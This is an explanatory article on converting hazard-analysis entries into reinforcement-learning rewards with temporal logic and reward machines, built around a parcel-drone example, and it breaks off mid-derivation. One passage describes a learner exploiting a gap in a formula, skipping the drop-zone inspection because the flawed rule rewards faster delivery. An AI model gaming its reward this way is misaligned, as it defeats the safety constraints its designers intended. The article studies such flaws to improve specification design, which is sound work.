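# Reward machines and temporal-logic specifications for turning hazard lists into reinforcement-learning rewards

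## Why is a list of hazards hard to turn into a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Before a system goes into operation, safety engineers carry out a hazard analysis, which produces a list of sentences such as "the brakes must not engage during a normal takeoff" or "the valve must not open until the tank has drained". To make a learning agent respect this list, someone has to convert the sentences into numbers. Much of the difficulty is that the usual reward depends on one step of a run, while many of the sentences concern several steps. Reward machines and temporal-logic specifications are formal ways to state what an agent should and should not do when a requirement concerns the order or timing of events.

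### What the agent maximises

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, set it out, the model has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $p$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, and it assigns each state a probability for every action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

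$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over all possible random outcomes. Discounting gives distant events less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. According to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), a Markov reward may be a function of the state, of the state and action, or of the state, action and next state, but not of the history. The restriction is useful because standard solution methods compute the value of a state once and reuse it however the agent got there. A reward over whole histories would need a separate value for each history, and the number of histories grows exponentially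 with their length.

### What a hazard analysis delivers

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no component breaks. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes a computer whose software worked as designed but disabled a spacecraft's thrusters while the craft was still in the air, because the computer's internal model wrongly indicated that it had landed.

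The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes hazard analysis in four steps. First, analysts list the losses that the people concerned will not accept, such as injury or a failed mission, and then the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Separating hazards from losses keeps attention on what engineers can influence. For example, they can prevent a nuclear plant from releasing radioactive material, even though they cannot control the wind. Second, the analysts diagram which controller commands what, and what feedback it gets. Third, they go through every command and ask when it would be an unsafe control action, meaning one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The problem may be that the controller gives the command, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it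 for too long or stops it too soon. Fourth, they work out why any of this might occur, from failed sensors to flawed control software.

Inverting the entries in a hazard list yields constraints. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes a requirement to keep the separation, and "the automatic brake acts during a normal takeoff" becomes a rule for the brake controller. A designer wants a learning agent to obey these constraints, but they are hard to express as a reward for two reasons. First, they depend on context. Every unsafe control action has to name the circumstances that make it unsafe, and Leveson and Thomas include previous actions among those an analyst may cite. Second, the constraints are absolute. STPA is a worst-case method, and its users do not estimate how likely the bad case is. They may rank the losses, but they do not specify how many late parcels are as bad as one near-collision.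 Maximising an average return requires such a ratio, so someone has to supply it.

### The parcel drone

Take a drone that learns to carry parcels to a marked drop zone. Its hazard list has three entries.

- H1: never come within 0.25 m of an obstacle.
- H2: never release the parcel before the drop zone has been seen clear.
- H3: after a low-battery warning, head for base. A loose version sets no deadline; a strict one allows 10 steps.

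The distance in H1 is the separation limit that *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) uses for a simulated delivery drone. H2 and H3 are invented. In STPA's terms, only H1 describes a hazard, which is a condition of the system. H2 and H3 describe unsafe control actions. In H2 the release command comes too early, and in H3 the drone doesn't give the return command or, in the strict version, gives it too late.

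H1 is easy to write as a reward. If the state includes the distance to the nearest obstacle, the designer can subtract a fixed penalty at every step where that distance is below 0.25 m. The penalty may be too small to keep the drone away from obstacles, but the state contains all the information needed to compute it.

H2 is different. Suppose the state records the drone's position, its battery charge, whether it has the parcel, and its current camera image. The drone can inspect the drop zone from 10 m up, but the hanging parcel blocks the camera's view at lower heights.

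| Step | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m up with the parcel; camera shows the zone clear | 10 m up with the parcel; camera still tilted forward, zone out of view |
| 2 | 2 m up with the parcel; no view of the zone | 2 m up with the parcel; no view of the zone |
| 3 | 2 m up; parcel on the ground | 2 m up; parcel on the ground |

Flight A satisfies H2 and flight B violates it. Nobody was standing in the zone in either flight, so both end in the same state. They also reach it through the same final action, a release command at 2 m. Any reward that depends only on the current state, or only on the state, action and next state, must therefore be the same for both releases. The policy also depends only on the state, so it prescribes the same behaviour at 2 m in both flights.

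A designer might reply that the flights differ at step 1, so the reward could distinguish them there with a bonus for a clear view. Let $a$ be the total reward up to the arrival at 2 m if the camera has shown the zone clear, and $b$ the total if it has not. Let $x$ be the total reward from then on for releasing the parcel, and $y$ the total for carrying it away. All four totals are after discounting. They give four possible returns.

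| | Release | Carry away |
|---|---|---|
| Zone seen clear | $a + x$ | $a + y$ |
| Zone not seen | $b + x$ (breaks H2) | $b + y$ |

For H2 to hold, a drone that has not seen the zone must do better by carrying the parcel away than by releasing it, so $y$ has to exceed $x$. But then $a + y$ also exceeds $a + x$, so a drone that has checked the zone does best to carry the parcel away too. If $x$ is instead larger than $y$, so that parcels get delivered, the drone releases whether or not it has looked. A large $a$ may still teach the drone to look first whenever it can, and its behaviour in calm conditions could be faultless. But if a gust pushes it down to 2 m before it has looked, releasing is still its best action.

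Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed in *Rewarding Behaviors* that a reward attached to a condition accrues at every step on which the condition holds, so the agent gains by keeping the condition true. If the bonus for a clear view is large enough relative to the reward for delivery, the drone will hover at 10 m with the drop zone in view instead of delivering.

Abel and colleagues proved that the limitation is general. They examined the reward hypothesis, the common assumption that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs, and for each kind found cases that no Markov reward captures. One of their examples has the same structure as the drone's task. It has two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one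 that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three accepted policies optimal also makes the rejected one optimal. If the designer asks only that the accepted policies beat the rejected one, a reward that is lower for the second action in each state is enough. But if the second actions are "skip the look" and "release the parcel", a drone that maximises this reward never delivers anything.

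These results are counterexamples. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues did not give necessary and sufficient conditions for a task to have a Markov reward, and it aims to give them for three classes of task. Abel and colleagues did supply algorithms that determine whether such a reward exists for a given task in a given finite environment.

### Adding memory

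All of this holds for the state as first described, but the designer can add one bit to it that switches on when the camera first shows the zone clear and then stays on. Flight A now reaches 2 m with the bit on, and flight B reaches it with the bit off. Because the two flights are in different states, $x$ can take a different value in each, and the conflict in the table disappears.

The claim that "no reward can express H2" is true only for some choices of state, and a rich enough state removes the problem. Bacchus and colleagues made this point and added that finding a good state takes "considerable cleverness". Storing the complete history would always work, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the run. Storing only what matters can take very little memory, as with the single bit for H2. The loose version of H3 also needs just one bit, to remember a warning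 that the drone has not yet acted on. The strict version needs that bit and a count of the steps since the warning. Other requirements need many states under any encoding. For example, if a reward depends on whether some condition held exactly $n$ steps ago, the state must distinguish $2^n$ histories, which is 1,024 for $n = 10$.

*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that requirements that need memory are more the norm than the exception in practice. A designer who adds this memory by hand for each line of a long hazard list has many chances to make a mistake, and a wrong bit changes which behavior is rewarded without producing a visible error.

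### Traces and labels

A more systematic method starts by separating the raw state, with its coordinates and camera pixels, from the few facts that the hazard list mentions. Each fact becomes a proposition, a statement that is true or false at each step. Five are enough for the drone: *near* (an obstacle is closer than 0.25 m), *clear* (the camera shows the drop zone clear), *release* (the drone lets go of the parcel), *low* (the battery warning sounds) and *home* (the drone is heading for base). A labelling function connects the raw state to these propositions. In the definition that Toro Icarte and colleagues use, it takes one step (a state, an action and the next state) and returns the set of propositions true at that step.

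The sequence of these sets over a run is called its trace. Flight A has the trace {*clear*}, {}, {*release*}, and flight B has {}, {}, {*release*}. The flights end in the same state but have different traces, so a reward based only on the present state could not distinguish them. All three entries can now be written as conditions on traces. H1 forbids *near* at any step. H2 forbids *release* until *clear* has appeared. H3 requires *home* to follow *low*, within 10 steps in the strict version. Linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", can express such conditions exactly.

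A hazard analysis already supplies much of the vocabulary. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) describes context tables. Each column is a variable in the controller's model of its surroundings, and each row is one combination of values. The analyst marks the rows in which a command would be hazardous, so the columns are natural candidates for propositions. Once the labels exist, a reward may need little else from the environment. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) presents monitors that produce a stream of rewards and rely only on a labelling function.

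The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas requires the context of an unsafe control action to name the actual conditions, not the controller's beliefs about them. The proposition *clear* doesn't meet this requirement because it records what the camera and its software report, and they may miss a child behind a hedge.

### Where the idea came from

Bacchus and colleagues illustrated the problem of history-dependent rewards in 1996 with an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it beforehand. They wrote such rewards in a temporal logic that refers to the past, and gave an algorithm that adds the necessary memory to the state so that ordinary planning methods apply. Their planner had a model of the environment. Methods for agents that must learn without one came much later. Belta and co-authors published a Q-learning method for signal temporal logic,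 a logic of real-valued measurements, in 2016, and Li, Littman, Hasanbeig and others followed in 2017 and 2018 with rewards based on linear temporal logic. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed the reward machine in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads labels and can give different rewards for the same move after different histories. Temporal logics and finite-state machines remain the most widely used ways to specify history-dependent rewards, according to *About Time* (2025), which extends reward machines to timed requirements. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines the two.

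## How does a hazard become a temporal-logic formula?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is ordinary true-or-false logic with a few added operators for time. Every possible trace either satisfies a formula or violates it. To translate a hazard, an analyst has to find a formula that a trace violates exactly when the hazard list forbids that trace. Each of the drone's three entries takes one line. General rules for translating a whole hazard analysis are harder to get right, and the published ones have gaps that a learning agent could exploit.

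### The operators

*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) builds the language from propositions, "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and two temporal operators, next ($X$) and until ($U$). Whether a formula is true at step $i$ of a trace depends on these rules:

- A proposition such as *near* is true at step $i$ if the trace lists it at that step.
- $X\varphi$ is true at step $i$ if $\varphi$ is true at step $i+1$.
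- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ is true at step $i$ if $\psi$ is true at some step $j \geq i$ and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ up to $j-1$.

"Not", "and", "or" ($\vee$) and "if ... then" ($\to$) keep their usual meanings. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $F\varphi$, is short for $\mathit{true}\;U\,\varphi$. "Always $\varphi$", written $G\varphi$, is short for $\neg F\neg\varphi$.

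H1, the rule about obstacles, becomes $G\,\neg\mathit{near}$.

H2 forbids releasing the parcel before the camera has shown the drop zone clear. The obvious attempt is $\neg\mathit{release}\;U\,\mathit{clear}$, but until also requires its second part to happen at some point. A drone that never gets a view of the zone and carries the parcel home would violate this formula, although it released nothing. The remedy is weak until ($W$), which drops that requirement. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of formulas, defines it as

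$$\varphi\,W\,\psi = (\varphi\,U\,\psi) \vee G\varphi$$

H2 is therefore $\neg\mathit{release}\;W\,\mathit{clear}$. Flight A satisfies it at step 1 because *clear* is true then. Flight B, which never gets a clear view, violates it at step 3.

The loose version of H3 is $G(\mathit{low} \to F\,\mathit{home})$: after every low-battery warning, the drone heads for base sooner or later. LTL has no clock, so the strict version has to count steps with nested nexts:

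$$G(\mathit{low} \to (\mathit{home} \vee X\,\mathit{home} \vee XX\,\mathit{home} \vee \dots \vee X^{10}\,\mathit{home}))$$

Signal temporal logic writes such a deadline directly as a time bound.

### Flights that end

Standard LTL describes infinite traces, but drone flights and training runs end. The finite-trace version, LTLf, has exactly the same syntax (*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, 2020), but some formulas change meaning. For example, $GF\,\mathit{home}$ means that the drone heads for base infinitely often on an infinite trace, but only that it is heading for base at the last step on a finite one.

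The next operator, $X$, needs the most care because the last step has no next step. LTLf makes $X\varphi$ false there, whatever $\varphi$ is. A second operator, weak next ($X_w$), is true at the last step and otherwise behaves like $X$. Suppose the warning in H3 sounds and the flight ends four steps later without a turn for base. With $X$, the drone has violated the strict version of H3, even though it had six of its ten steps left, while with $X_w$ it has satisfied it. A designer who cuts training runs off at a time limit has to decide whether such a run should count as a violation.

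A common alternative, which Bauer and Haslum examine in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, is to treat the last state as if it repeated forever and then apply ordinary LTL. Under that convention, the drone in the example violates H3 because the repeated state does not include *home*.

### Rules for a whole analysis

Translating three entries by hand is manageable, but a real analysis may contain hundreds. Petzold and von Hanxleden propose rules that generate the formulas from context tables. Each rule uses *ctx*, the combination of conditions that makes a command unsafe, and *cmd*, the sending of the command. STPA usually sorts unsafe control actions into four categories, which are listed in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Petzold and von Hanxleden instead sort unsafe control actions into six types, with one rule for each. They have no separate rule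 for "in the wrong order", which the four-category scheme groups with "too early" and "too late".

| Type | Formula | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | $G(\mathit{ctx} \to \neg\mathit{cmd})$ | No command while the context holds |
| Not provided | $(\mathit{ctx} \to S) \wedge G((\neg\mathit{ctx} \wedge X\,\mathit{ctx}) \to X\,S)$ | At least one command in each unbroken stretch of the context |
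| Too late | $(\mathit{ctx} \to \mathit{cmd}) \wedge G(\neg\mathit{ctx} \to X(\mathit{ctx} \to \mathit{cmd}))$ | A command at the very step the context begins |
| Too early | $G((\neg\mathit{ctx} \wedge X\,\mathit{ctx}) \to \neg\mathit{cmd})$ | No command at the step just before the context begins |
| Applied too long | $G((\mathit{ctx} \wedge \mathit{cmd}) \to X(\neg\mathit{ctx} \to \neg\mathit{cmd}))$ | A command active in the context stops when the context ends |
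| Stopped too soon | $G((\mathit{ctx} \wedge \mathit{cmd}) \to X(\neg\mathit{cmd} \to \neg\mathit{ctx}))$ | A command active in the context continues until the context ends |

In the "not provided" row, $S$ stands for $(\mathit{cmd}\,R\,\mathit{ctx}) \wedge F\,\mathit{cmd}$. The release operator $R$ requires the context to last up to and including the first command, or forever if no command comes. $F\,\mathit{cmd}$ requires a command to come, so $S$ is equivalent to the shorter $\mathit{ctx}\;U\,(\mathit{ctx} \wedge \mathit{cmd})$. The parts outside $G$ in the "not provided" and "too late" rows cover traces that begin with the context already true.

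"Not provided" has two possible readings. In an earlier set of rules, Abdulkhaleq and co-authors used $G(\mathit{ctx} \to \mathit{cmd})$, which requires the command at every step of the context. Petzold and von Hanxleden object that this formula also rules out late commands and early stops, which have their own types, so they require only one command in each unbroken stretch of the context. For H3, suppose the battery warning sounds continuously until the drone lands. The every-step reading requires the drone to head for base the whole time. Under the once-per-stretch reading, it can turn towards base for one step and then resume the delivery. The "stopped too soon" rule would forbid that, but only if the analyst has also listed that entry.

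Their objections to the earlier timing rules are more serious. For "too late", Abdulkhaleq and co-authors proposed

$$G((\mathit{ctx} \to \mathit{cmd}) \wedge \neg(\mathit{ctx}\;U\,\mathit{cmd}))$$

Petzold and von Hanxleden give a counterexample in which the context and the command both hold from the first step. The command is not late, but the trace violates the formula because $\mathit{ctx}\;U\,\mathit{cmd}$ is true at any step where the command is true. The second half of the formula therefore bans the command at every step, and the first half requires it whenever the context holds, so only traces in which neither ever occurs satisfy both. The earlier "too early" rule swaps *ctx* and *cmd* and has the same defect. Applied to H2, with *clear* as the context and *release* as the command, it accepts only a drone that never sees the drop zone clear and never delivers a parcel.

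The newer rules assume infinite traces, so they need adjusting for runs that end. In LTLf, the "too late" rule counts every run that finishes outside the context as a violation, because $X(\mathit{ctx} \to \mathit{cmd})$ is false at the last step. Replacing $X$ with weak next fixes this, and the "applied too long" and "stopped too soon" rules need the same change. The $X$ before *ctx* in the "too early" and "not provided" rules must stay, because weak next would count the end of a run as the start of the context.

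### Testing the rules on traces

Petzold and von Hanxleden say their "too early" rule ensures that the controller does not send the command before the context begins, but the formula checks only one step of that period. The table below applies the formula to H2 and compares it with weak until.

| Trace | "Too early" rule | $\neg\mathit{release}\;W\,\mathit{clear}$ |
|---|---|---|
| {}, {*release*}, {*clear*} | violated | violated |
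| {*release*}, {}, {*clear*} | satisfied | violated |
| {}, {}, {*release*} (flight B) | satisfied | violated |
| {*clear*}, {}, {*release*} (flight A) | satisfied | satisfied |

The rule applies only just before the context begins, so a release two steps early passes. Flight B also passes, because the camera never shows the zone clear and the context therefore never begins.

The "too early" rule also depends on the future, since a command is wrong only if the context starts one step later. For this reason, Petzold and von Hanxleden could not build the rule into the controllers they generate. Weak until depends only on what has already happened, but it stops constraining the drone after the first clear view. If the drone carries several parcels, the designer has to restart the requirement for each one, for example with $G(\mathit{load} \to (\neg\mathit{release}\;W\,\mathit{clear}))$, where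 *load* marks the pickup of a new parcel.

The "applied too long" rule has a similar gap. Petzold and von Hanxleden demonstrate their method on an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed automatically. Suppose the hazard is that the car keeps accelerating after it has reached its set speed. The context is "below the set speed" and the command is "accelerate". A car that accelerates straight through the set speed violates the rule. A car that coasts for one step at the set speed and then accelerates again satisfies it, because the rule looks only one step past the end of the context. A version with weak until closes the gap:

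$$G((\mathit{ctx} \wedge X\,\neg\mathit{ctx}) \to X(\neg\mathit{cmd}\;W\,\mathit{ctx}))$$

Once the context ends, this formula forbids the command until the context returns. It also covers a car that releases the accelerator one step before the set speed and presses it again one step after. However, it forbids acceleration above the set speed for any other reason, such as getting out of another vehicle's way. The analyst has to decide whether that is acceptable given the hazard.

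### Why the gaps matter more for a learner

Petzold and von Hanxleden wrote their rules for model checking, in which a program searches a model of a system for a trace that violates a formula. Engineers design the controller for other reasons, so a gap in a formula does harm only if their design happens to behave in the way the formula overlooks. The controllers that Petzold and von Hanxleden generate are even less likely to behave that way, because the construction starts with no transitions between commands and adds only those that an entry in the analysis requires. Nothing therefore prompts the cruise control to accelerate again after a pause.

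A reinforcement learner will tend to exploit such a gap whenever doing so increases its reward. Suppose the drone gets more reward for a faster delivery and loses reward whenever it violates the "too early" rule. Inspecting the drop zone takes time, so Flight B, which skips the inspection and violates nothing, gets more reward than a flight that inspects first. The policy that maximizes reward is never to inspect. Using the formula as a reward therefore creates a flaw that a model checker using the same formula would only have failed to detect in an existing design.

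### Ready-made patterns

A designer can also start from formulas that others have already tested. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, offered a catalogue of recurring requirements with a ready translation for each. They developed it by examining more than 500 specifications, according to the lecture slides *SPECS Patterns*. Three of the patterns match the drone's entries:

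- **Absence:** $P$ never happens, $G\,\neg P$. This is H1.
- **Precedence:** $P$ happens only after $S$, $\neg P\;W\,S$. This is H2.
- **Response:** $S$ follows every $P$, $G(P \to F\,S)$. This is the loose H3.

Each pattern also has scopes, which limit it to part of a run. "No release before the zone is clear" calls for the precedence pattern, but its wording can lead a designer to choose absence with the scope "before". Specification Patterns translates absence with that scope as $F\,R \to (\neg P\;U\,R)$, which for the drone is $F\,\mathit{clear} \to (\neg\mathit{release}\;U\,\mathit{clear})$. If the camera never shows the zone clear, the "if" part is false and the whole formula is true, so flight B passes again.

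Dwyer's catalogue also has variants for more specific requirements. *Property Specification Pattern Notes* shows how to ban an event between a trigger and its response by replacing $F$ with $U$ (until). For the drone, $G(\mathit{low} \to (\neg\mathit{release}\;U\,\mathit{home}))$ forbids dropping the parcel between the battery warning and the turn for base.

### How well people write and read formulas

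In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied misunderstandings of LTL over two years. In the first round, 90 students on a university logic course wrote and answered questions for one another. Greenman and colleagues then gave the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 other students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating English into LTL, the course students made errors in 47% of their answers, the researchers in 28% and the talk-aloud students in 47%. Error rates were lower for translating LTL into English, at 23%, 15% and 24% respectively. These rates probably overstate the errors in routine work because the questions were chosen for their difficulty.

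The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". Without its $G$, H3 becomes $\mathit{low} \to F\,\mathit{home}$, which applies only if the battery is low at the first step, so a drone that takes off with a full battery satisfies it whatever happens later. When reading formulas, half of the second-year students and 9 of the 11 talk-aloud students mistook "until" for "weak until", and H2 depends on the difference. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports that even experts made mistakes about LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces.

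Checking a finished formula may be harder than these results suggest. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, showed 62 people specifications for a robot team in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some satisfying plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Most of their answers were right for specifications that guaranteed a win but wrong for those that allowed a loss.

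A reward designer has the same task, to find behaviour that satisfies the formula but still does harm. Participants familiar with formal methods scored higher, but these 13 were about as confident when wrong as when right. Presenting the formula as indented English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference. The participants were new to the game and most had no relevant training, so the results are weak evidence of how a practised safety team would perform. Still, Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and found no test of that claim on people other than the papers' authors.

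### Translation by language models

Language models now do much of this translation, and their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of formula. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas by generating random formulas, turning them into English by fixed rules and having language models reword the results. A program then checked whether each translation was logically equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 67.7% and GPT-5.5 on 62.8% without worked examples, and accuracy fell as formulas grew larger and more deeply nested. Some of the difficulty came from the test sentences. The researchers inspected each sentence that every model failed on, and eventually rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases.

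Hazard lists mostly need short, familiar formulas, which language models handle better. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra once each on three sets of instructions. The models scored 74.0% and 73.3% on sentences from Bayat and colleagues' data, and 97.2% and 96.2% on 599 commands for a mine rover, built from eleven families of patterns. A small model they trained to choose from a fixed catalogue of patterns scored 95.4% on the rover commands. It always produces a well-formed formula, but it can't express requirements outside the catalogue. Even at 97% accuracy, a list of 100 hazards would contain about three wrong formulas.

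Translation results vary more when requirements are worded more loosely. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six language models on 15 requirements written without a fixed structure. On average, the models succeeded on the first attempt about 75% of the time, but the rate ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the requirement. On the hardest requirement, only two of the six models produced a correct formula in five attempts.

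Errors also arise in linking words to propositions. When Bayat and colleagues replaced abstract placeholders with a robot's coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell to 48.4%. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found the same weakness in older models such as GPT-4o, which often wrote valid formulas about propositions that did not exist in the system. Context tables reduce this problem because they fix the variables before anyone writes a formula.

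Bayat and colleagues try to catch wrong translations by converting each formula back into English and asking the user to confirm it. This check may be unreliable, because participants in the study by Siu and colleagues were no better at judging English versions than symbolic ones. Testing against examples is more promising. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) supplies traces that should satisfy each requirement and traces that should violate it, so a program can check a translation without a human reader. A safety team can write such traces before it writes any formula. For H2, flight B alone would expose both the "too early" rule and the misapplied absence pattern.

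## Which hazards can a monitor catch as they happen?

A monitor is a small automaton that reads a trace one step at a time during a run and reports a violation once the steps so far prove one. It can catch every violation of some requirements. For example, a drone that flies too close to a wall has broken H1 at that step, whatever it does afterwards. But a monitor can never report a violation of the loose version of H3, because however long a drone has ignored a low-battery warning, it could still turn for base at the next step.

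### Bad and good prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define the difference through the finite beginnings of infinite traces. A bad prefix for a requirement is a finite trace whose every infinite continuation violates the requirement. A good prefix is a finite trace whose every infinite continuation satisfies it. Two classes of requirement follow:

- A **safety property** is one where every violating trace begins with a bad prefix.
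- A **co-safety property** is one where every satisfying trace begins with a good prefix.

A requirement is a co-safety requirement exactly when its negation is a safety requirement. For example, "the drone heads for base at some point", $F\,\mathit{home}$, is a co-safety requirement because its negation, $G\,\neg\mathit{home}$, is a safety requirement.

H1 is a safety property, since any trace that contains *near* is a bad prefix. H2 is also a safety property, and its bad prefixes are the traces in which *release* occurs at a step where *clear* has not yet appeared. For the strict version of H3, a bad prefix contains a warning followed by 10 more steps, with no *home* at the warning or in those steps. The loose version has no bad prefixes, because any finite trace can still satisfy it if the drone heads for base from then on.

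These definitions cover all sequences of labels, including ones the drone cannot physically produce. Suppose the drone is 1 m from a wall and flying towards it too fast to stop. A collision is certain, but the trace so far is not a bad prefix, because the definitions still allow a next step without *near*. The monitor catches the hazard when it happens, which may be well after it became unavoidable.

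### Splitting a requirement in two

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined the opposite kind of requirement, a liveness property, as one that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy. The loose H3 is an example. They also proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

The argument has an elementary version. Let $P$ be the set of traces that satisfy some requirement, and let $\bar{P}$ be the set of traces with no bad prefix for $P$. $\bar{P}$ contains $P$ and is a safety property. Let $L$ be the set of all traces except those in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. A trace in both $\bar{P}$ and $L$ must be in $P$, and every trace in $P$ is in both, so their conjunction is exactly $P$. To see that $L$ is a liveness property, take any finite trace. If some continuation is in $P$, that continuation is in $L$. If none is, the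 finite trace is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside $\bar{P}$ and therefore in $L$.

Alpern and Schneider's own example is "until". The first attempt at H2, $\neg\mathit{release}\;U\,\mathit{clear}$, splits into

$$(\neg\mathit{release}\;W\,\mathit{clear}) \wedge F\,\mathit{clear}$$

The left half is the correct H2, and the right half adds an unwanted requirement. A monitor can catch every violation of the left half, but it can never confirm a violation of the right half while the flight continues.

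### Reading the class off the formula

A designer can often tell a formula's class from its operators. The designer first puts the formula into negation normal form, in which "not" appears only directly before propositions. An implication $\varphi \to \psi$ becomes $\neg\varphi \vee \psi$, and negations move inwards, turning $\neg G\varphi$ into $F\neg\varphi$ and $\neg F\varphi$ into $G\neg\varphi$. If the only temporal operators left are next, always and release ($X$, $G$, $R$), the formula is a safety property, a result that Kupferman and Vardi credit to Sistla. If they are next, eventually and until ($X$, $F$, $U$), it is a co-safety property. Weak until ($W$) is also a safety operator because $\varphi\,W\,\psi$ is equivalent to $\psi\,R\,(\varphi \vee \psi)$.

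| Entry | Negation normal form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | $G\,\neg\mathit{near}$ | Safety |
| H2 | $\mathit{clear}\;R\,(\neg\mathit{release} \vee \mathit{clear})$ | Safety |
| H3, no deadline | $G(\neg\mathit{low} \vee F\,\mathit{home})$ | Liveness |
| H3, 10 steps | $G(\neg\mathit{low} \vee \mathit{home} \vee X\,\mathit{home} \vee \dots \vee X^{10}\,\mathit{home})$ | Safety |

The deadline moves H3 from one class to the other because it replaces $F$ with a finite list of next operators. The choice of 10 needs its own justification, such as the distance the drone can fly on its remaining charge.

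The operator test can miss safety properties. The misapplied absence pattern for H2, $F\,\mathit{clear} \to (\neg\mathit{release}\;U\,\mathit{clear})$, is equivalent to $G\,\neg\mathit{clear} \vee (\neg\mathit{release}\;U\,\mathit{clear})$, which mixes $G$ with $U$. It is still a safety property, because a trace violates it only if a release comes before the first clear view, and the step with that view completes a bad prefix. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. A monitor for the H2 formula can also report a violation long after the release. If the drone drops the parcel at step 1 and the camera first shows the zone clear at step 50, the monitor reports the violation at step 50.

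Of the six formula types that Petzold and von Hanxleden derive from STPA, five use only $G$ and $X$ and are therefore safety properties. The sixth, "not provided", requires $\mathit{ctx}\;U\,(\mathit{ctx} \wedge \mathit{cmd})$ at the start of each period in which the context holds. This combines a safety property, that the period must not end before the command is given, with a liveness property, that the period must not last forever without the command. Suppose the context is a battery warning that sounds until the drone lands or loses power. If the drone never turns for base, the monitor can report this only when the warning stops, and by then the drone may be on the ground in the wrong place. A monitor for a missing command is therefore usually useful only if the command has a deadline.

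Safety properties also never require progress, so a drone that never leaves its charger satisfies all three entries. Petzold and von Hanxleden encountered the same limit with the controllers they generate, and extended STPA with "desired control actions" to cover liveness.

### Building the monitor for H2

Formula progression is a way to turn a formula into a monitor. After each step, it rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, uses it to evaluate formulas during training episodes. Write $[\varphi]_\sigma$ for what remains of $\varphi$ after a step with label $\sigma$, the set of propositions true at that step. A proposition becomes *true* if it is in $\sigma$ and *false* otherwise, and "not", "and" and "or" work as usual. The temporal operators follow rules that Kupferman and Vardi list as the transitions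 of an automaton:

$$[X\varphi]_\sigma = \varphi$$

$$[\varphi\,U\,\psi]_\sigma = [\psi]_\sigma \vee ([\varphi]_\sigma \wedge \varphi\,U\,\psi)$$

$$[\varphi\,R\,\psi]_\sigma = [\psi]_\sigma \wedge ([\varphi]_\sigma \vee \varphi\,R\,\psi)$$

Weak until has the same rule as until, with $W$ in place of $U$. For H2 this gives

$$[\neg\mathit{release}\;W\,\mathit{clear}]_\sigma = [\mathit{clear}]_\sigma \vee ([\neg\mathit{release}]_\sigma \wedge \neg\mathit{release}\;W\,\mathit{clear})$$

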